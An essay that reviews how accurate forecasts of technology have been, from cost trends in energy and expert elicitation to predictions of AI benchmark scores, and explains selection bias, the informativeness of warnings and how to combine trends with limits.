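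The cost of phthalic anhydride, one of the 53 remaining products, fell by about 8% a year in a record that ends in the early 1970s, long after work on the naphthalene process had stalled. A forecaster who followed the product's cost would have done better than one who followed the naphthalene process, because the product's trend included the switch to another raw material.

Moore's law has also passed a test of this kind on computer processors. According to *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of the field, Zhang and colleagues fitted it to transistor counts from 1970 to 2014 and forecast the next four years. All the actual counts fell within the forecast ranges, even though Intel admitted during those years that its pace had slowed. But in another test in the review, on data from an aircraft yearbook, equations in which technologies influence one another's growth predicted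 better than either Moore's law or logistic curves.

### Experts against formulas

Organisations that want a forecast usually ask experts. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng et al., 2021) checks two kinds of forecast for energy technologies against actual costs in 2019: the cost ranges that specialists gave in earlier surveys, and forecasts made from Wright's and Moore's laws starting in the same period.

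The formulas' ranges contained the real cost much more often, and their central forecasts were closer for five of the six technologies. But both methods overestimated costs for five of the six. Meng and colleagues think government policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector in ways past trends didn't reflect.

*Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, published by the Italian climate research centre CMCC, warns against concluding that formulas generally beat experts. The study could compare only six technologies over at most ten years, and the same policies affected several of them, so it amounts to fewer than six independent tests.

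Overconfidence is a wider problem. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, report that actual values too often fall outside the ranges experts give. The errors can go in either direction. Wind power experts surveyed by Berkeley Lab in 2015 expected costs to fall more slowly than they did, according to the lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions*. Forecasts of nuclear power costs in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades, according to Farmer and Lafond.

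Experts who forecast a slowdown are sometimes right. In *Energy Technology Expert Elicitations* (Bistline, 2013), specialists expected the efficiency of gas turbines in power stations to improve more slowly than in the past. The best gas-fired stations have since gone from about 61% to about 64% efficiency. That fits a forecast of slow gains, but without a number from the specialists, it is hard to judge how accurate they were.

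It may help to ask experts about a technology's design instead of its future price, since they may know the design well without having any special insight into the price. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Sievert and colleagues asked specialists to judge how complex a technology's design was and how much engineers had to customise it for each site. They then used the past record of similar technologies to convert these answers into a rate of cost reduction. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the resulting ranges overlapped with 83 to 100% of actual costs.

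### How AI forecasts turned out

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, paid professional forecasters to predict the best scores on four AI benchmarks. *AI forecasting two years in*, his later review, explains that they had to give a forecast for 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The first results came in after less than a year:

| Benchmark, June 2022 | Central forecast | Result |
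|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 13% | 50% |
| MMLU (knowledge in many subjects) | 57% | 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73% | 75% |
| CIFAR-10 with altered pictures | 70% | 67% |

The forecasters badly underestimated language models, and both results fell far out in the tails of their forecast distributions. They slightly overestimated progress in defending image classifiers, where the best score had stopped rising, so assuming that AI always progresses faster than expected would have led to a wrong forecast on that safety benchmark.

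Part of the overconfidence came from the contest's website, which limited how wide a range people could enter. In a comment on *AI forecasting one year in*, one forecaster guessed that with wider limits the MMLU result might have fallen inside his 90% range, but the MATH result would very probably still have been outside it. Extrapolation could not have improved the MATH forecast either, because according to the same discussion, only two models had published results on the test, too few to estimate a reliable trend.

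The pessimistic forecasters of 2021 may have underestimated AI progress partly because they expected companies to spend much less on AI than they did. If so, progress per dollar could have been close to what they expected, or even slower, while progress per year was much faster. Nobody asked them to forecast spending, so we can't separate their error about spending from their error about progress per dollar.

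The Forecasting Research Institute held a larger tournament in 2022, with 169 participants. Some were experts in AI or other subjects, and others were "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record on earlier questions. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did equally well overall.

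On AI, though, both groups were too cautious, and the superforecasters more so. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists MATH, MMLU and a reading test, QuALITY, as benchmarks on which models scored much higher than people had expected. The experts' median forecast for when an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2035, but it happened in July 2025. A good record of forecasting elections and wars evidently doesn't guarantee good forecasts about a technology whose inputs are growing several-fold a year.

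The institute now also surveys a standing panel of AI experts. In 2026 it concluded from recent benchmark results that the panel's median member was still substantially underestimating progress.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. The forecast for RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, was also about right. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The biggest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. These forecasts were much better than the record of 2022, but the two misses were again underestimates.

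Extrapolation would have done better than the experts on some of these questions, but its accuracy depends on which years of data the forecaster uses. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about one hour. METR's trend since 2019, a doubling every seven months, gives 3.6 hours for March 2026. The faster pace of 2024 and early 2025, a doubling about every four months, gives 9.5 hours. METR measured at least 16 hours for the early version of Claude Mythos Preview it tested that month, so both extrapolations were too low, and the one based on the longer record was further off.

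The Epoch Capabilities Index was easier to predict in 2026. At the start of the year, the best score was 154 and had been rising by about 15.5 points a year, which implies about 164 at the beginning of September. GPT-6 Astra scored 167. (Epoch AI recalculates the index when it adds new tests, so a difference of a point or two means little.)

### Forecasts that expected too much

People who follow AI closely have often overestimated its pace. *AI 2027* described how capabilities would grow month by month from its publication in April 2025. Comparisons with actual events have put progress at 65% to about 75% of the pace in the scenario. If that continued, a development that the scenario places two years after publication would take about three years at 65%, or two years and eight months at 75%.

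This is a modest error for such a bold forecast. A forecast of no progress would score 0% on the same scale, and many people who expected a plateau were further from the truth than the scenario. But the grading mostly covers measures that outsiders can check, such as benchmark scores and company revenue. In Naam's comparison with real work inside AI companies, the scenario was far more than a third too fast. Assuming a constant ratio is also generous, because progress in the scenario accelerates sharply once AI takes over AI research, and the scenario's later stages remain untested.

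Forecasts of more distant goals have moved later too. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the median date for the first general AI system was 2031 at the end of 2024. By July 2026 it was October 2032. After a year and a half of rapid progress on benchmarks, forecasters thought the goal was still about as far away as before. This may be partly because the question also requires a robot that can assemble a complicated model car, and a language model's progress in mathematics does little to help with that. Nobody can say which median was more accurate until the question resolves, but people who had planned for 2031 had reason to revise their plans.

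Open Philanthropy looked for a consistent bias in an earlier Metaculus tournament on AI that offered prize money for accuracy. Participants had underestimated progress on benchmarks, but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. This could explain why sceptics and enthusiasts can each point to forecasts that failed, since sceptics tend to be wrong about test scores and enthusiasts about what happens outside the tests.

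### Why a list of failed pessimists proves little

Lists of experts who said that something couldn't be done contain almost no information about how reliable pessimists are, even though the quotations are usually real. Articles about technology often begin with such lists, and common examples include the committee of June 1940 and the engineers who kept announcing the end of optical lithography.

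Suppose that 500 people forecast a slowdown in some technology and 80% of them are right, while another 500 forecast continued progress and 60% of them are right. The 100 failed pessimists would be enough to fill a book. If the book left out the 200 failed optimists, its readers would come away distrusting the pessimists, even though the pessimists were right more often.

Some predictions of rapid progress have also failed. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), the historian Henry Adams extrapolated in 1909 from the growth of coal mining to technology and thought in general, and expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In about 1970, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky reportedly predicted that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years.

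Selection also occurs because people remember a pessimist when the thing he ruled out later became famous. Engineers who correctly said in 1965 that some type of engine would never be economical are unlikely to be quoted today, because the engine has been forgotten.

To avoid a biased sample, researchers have to choose which forecasts to include before they know how those forecasts turned out, or at least without looking for failures. Fye and colleagues took a similar approach in 2013 with a large sample of published technology forecasts. Quantitative methods were more accurate about dates, and forecasts for the near future were more accurate than those for the distant future. Experts were better at predicting whether something would happen at all. People were as likely to expect an event too late as too early, which is evidence against the idea that experts are naturally pessimistic.

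Mullins, in *Retrospective Analysis Longterm Forecasts*, collected 435 forecasts and left out 12 extreme ones. Every method did better than an uninformed guess, and trend analysis beat expert opinion. As in the earlier study by Fye and colleagues, including Mullins, predicted dates were too early as often as they were too late. However, forecasts for more than 20 years ahead were no less accurate than forecasts for ten years ahead, which contradicts the earlier study.

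Kott and Perconti (2018) studied a narrower set of forecasts, made in the 1990s, about which military technologies would exist by 2020. They asked experts to grade each forecast and judged the overall accuracy to be quite high. The forecasters were specialists in a field with long development programmes, and many of the weapons of 2020 already existed as plans or prototypes when they wrote. One shouldn't expect forecasts about AI to be as accurate.

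All three studies mainly sampled forecasts that something would appear by some date. Few people publish dated forecasts that a technology will improve more slowly, so the systematic record contains much more evidence about inventions than about plateaus. It is still a reason to prefer forecasts based on trends to those based on opinion, and to distrust claims that experts' errors all go one way.

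### What a warning is worth

A forecaster who warns before most slowdowns may still be a poor guide if he also warns in most other years. Suppose, in an invented example, that progress slows in 10% of years, and that one forecaster warns in 80% of those years and 60% of the others. A second forecaster warns in 50% of the slow years but only 5% of the others.

| In 1,000 years | Frequent warnings | Selective warnings |
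|---|---|---|
| Warnings in the 100 slow years | 80 | 50 |
| Warnings in the 900 other years | 540 | 45 |
| Chance of a slowdown after a warning | 13% | 53% |
| Chance of a slowdown without a warning | 5% | 6% |

After a warning from the frequent forecaster, the chance of a slowdown is 80/(80 + 540), or about 13%, barely above the 10% before any warning. The selective forecaster misses half of the slowdowns, but a warning from him raises the chance to 53%. A warning multiplies the odds of a slowdown by the ratio of the forecaster's warning rate when a slowdown follows to his rate when none does. That ratio is 80 to 60, or about 1.3, for the first forecaster and 50 to 5, or 10, for the second.

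The frequent warner predicted four out of five slowdowns. His silence is more informative than his warnings because it halves the estimated chance of a slowdown.

Prominent people have announced limits to AI in nearly every year since 2022. If such warnings appear every year whether or not progress is about to slow, this year's warning is not evidence of a slowdown. A particular critic may have warned only once and for good reasons, so it helps to check how often that person has warned before using the same kind of argument.

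Gordon Moore's 1975 forecast is a good example of a selective warning, because he stopped predicting annual doubling only when he could name a source of past growth that engineers had nearly used up.

Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, suggests that to make warnings more selective, people who believe language models have a fundamental limit should commit in advance to a specific thing the models will never do, and admit their mistake if a model does it. Carlini, a computer scientist, was such a sceptic himself around 2021, when he was fairly certain that training a model to predict the next word could not produce coherent answers longer than a few paragraphs. He still expects some obstacle to end exponential growth, but says he has no idea what it will be.

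His proposal would weed out warnings that no result could contradict, provided that the commitment also has a date.

### When extrapolation fails

A trend continues only as long as whatever drives it. Carlini gives the example of NASA, whose share of the US federal budget rose from 0.1% in 1958 to about 4% in 1965. Someone who extended the progress of those years would have expected a base on the moon and people on Mars. But by 1970 the share had halved, and no one has walked on the moon since 1972. NASA's achievements up to 1965 gave no sign of this slowdown, but its budget could not have grown fortyfold again without exceeding all federal spending. Growth in the big AI companies' capital spending is similarly limited, though less severely.

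Trends can also speed up. Berkeley Lab estimates that the cost of onshore wind power fell two to four times as fast with each doubling of capacity in the late 2010s as it had over the long run. Rocket launches had a similar shift around 2010. *From Sputnik to Starship* forecasts that the cost of putting a kilogram into orbit will fall from about $3,800 to $300 by 2040 if the weight launched keeps growing at its average rate since 2010. Using the average rate over the last 30 years gives a more conservative forecast. Both periods are defensible, and no formula for the error accounts for the possibility that the forecaster chose the wrong one.

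Forecasts also depend on how the forecaster sets up the calculation. *The structure of technological learning* studies equipment that makes hydrogen from water, and finds that equally reasonable models give materially different costs even with the same rate of learning. In one model, for example, a European factory's costs may fall with every machine built anywhere, while in another they fall only with machines of the same type.

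Extrapolation fails more predictably when a measure has a ceiling, as benchmark scores and processor clock speeds do. Forecasters then need an argument about the limit, but it is hard to know when that argument should override the trend.

### Combining a trend with a limit or a shortage

Gambhir (2021) recommends checking a cost trend against possible bottlenecks in materials and against basic limits on efficiency. Coal power is a convenient case. Fuel makes up about 40% of the cost of the electricity, according to Farmer and Lafond, and the price of coal has shown no long-term trend for over a century. Suppose, to invent a favourable case, that all the other costs fall by 10% a year. The total then falls by 6% in the first year, and a forecaster could either extend that 6% or treat the two parts separately:

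| Year | Fuel and other costs forecast separately | First year's 6% fall extended |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 61 | 54 |
| 20 | 47 | 29 |

The simple extension drops below the cost of the fuel alone after about 15 years, so it must fail before then. For the first five years the two forecasts differ by less than three points, so the limit hardly matters. The forecaster can therefore calculate when the trend would reach the limit and ignore the limit if that date is far beyond the forecast period. Otherwise, the forecaster can split the total into parts.

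He should also check what the limit depends on. Power stations turn only about a third of the energy in coal into electricity, so a station twice as efficient would halve the floor, from 40 to 20. That would be a very large improvement, but the cost of solar panels halves about every seven and a half years.

An exhaustion argument lowers the forecast growth of an input instead of setting a floor. In an invented example, an ability doubles every six months if compute keeps growing at its present rate, but only once a year if the growth of compute halves. Over three years, the ability grows 64-fold in the first case and 8-fold in the second.

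The forecaster then has to estimate how likely the second case is. If he puts the chance of a shortage at 60% and the chance that developers find no substitute at 50%, the slower path has a 30% chance. He should keep 64-fold as the most likely result and extend the lower end of the range to 8-fold or less. Averaging the number of doublings on the two paths would give a 34-fold gain, which is a worse forecast because neither path leads to that result.

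Most of the exhaustion arguments about AI left out the second of those two chances. If the same forecaster had not allowed for a substitute, he would have given the slower path a 60% chance and made it his main forecast.
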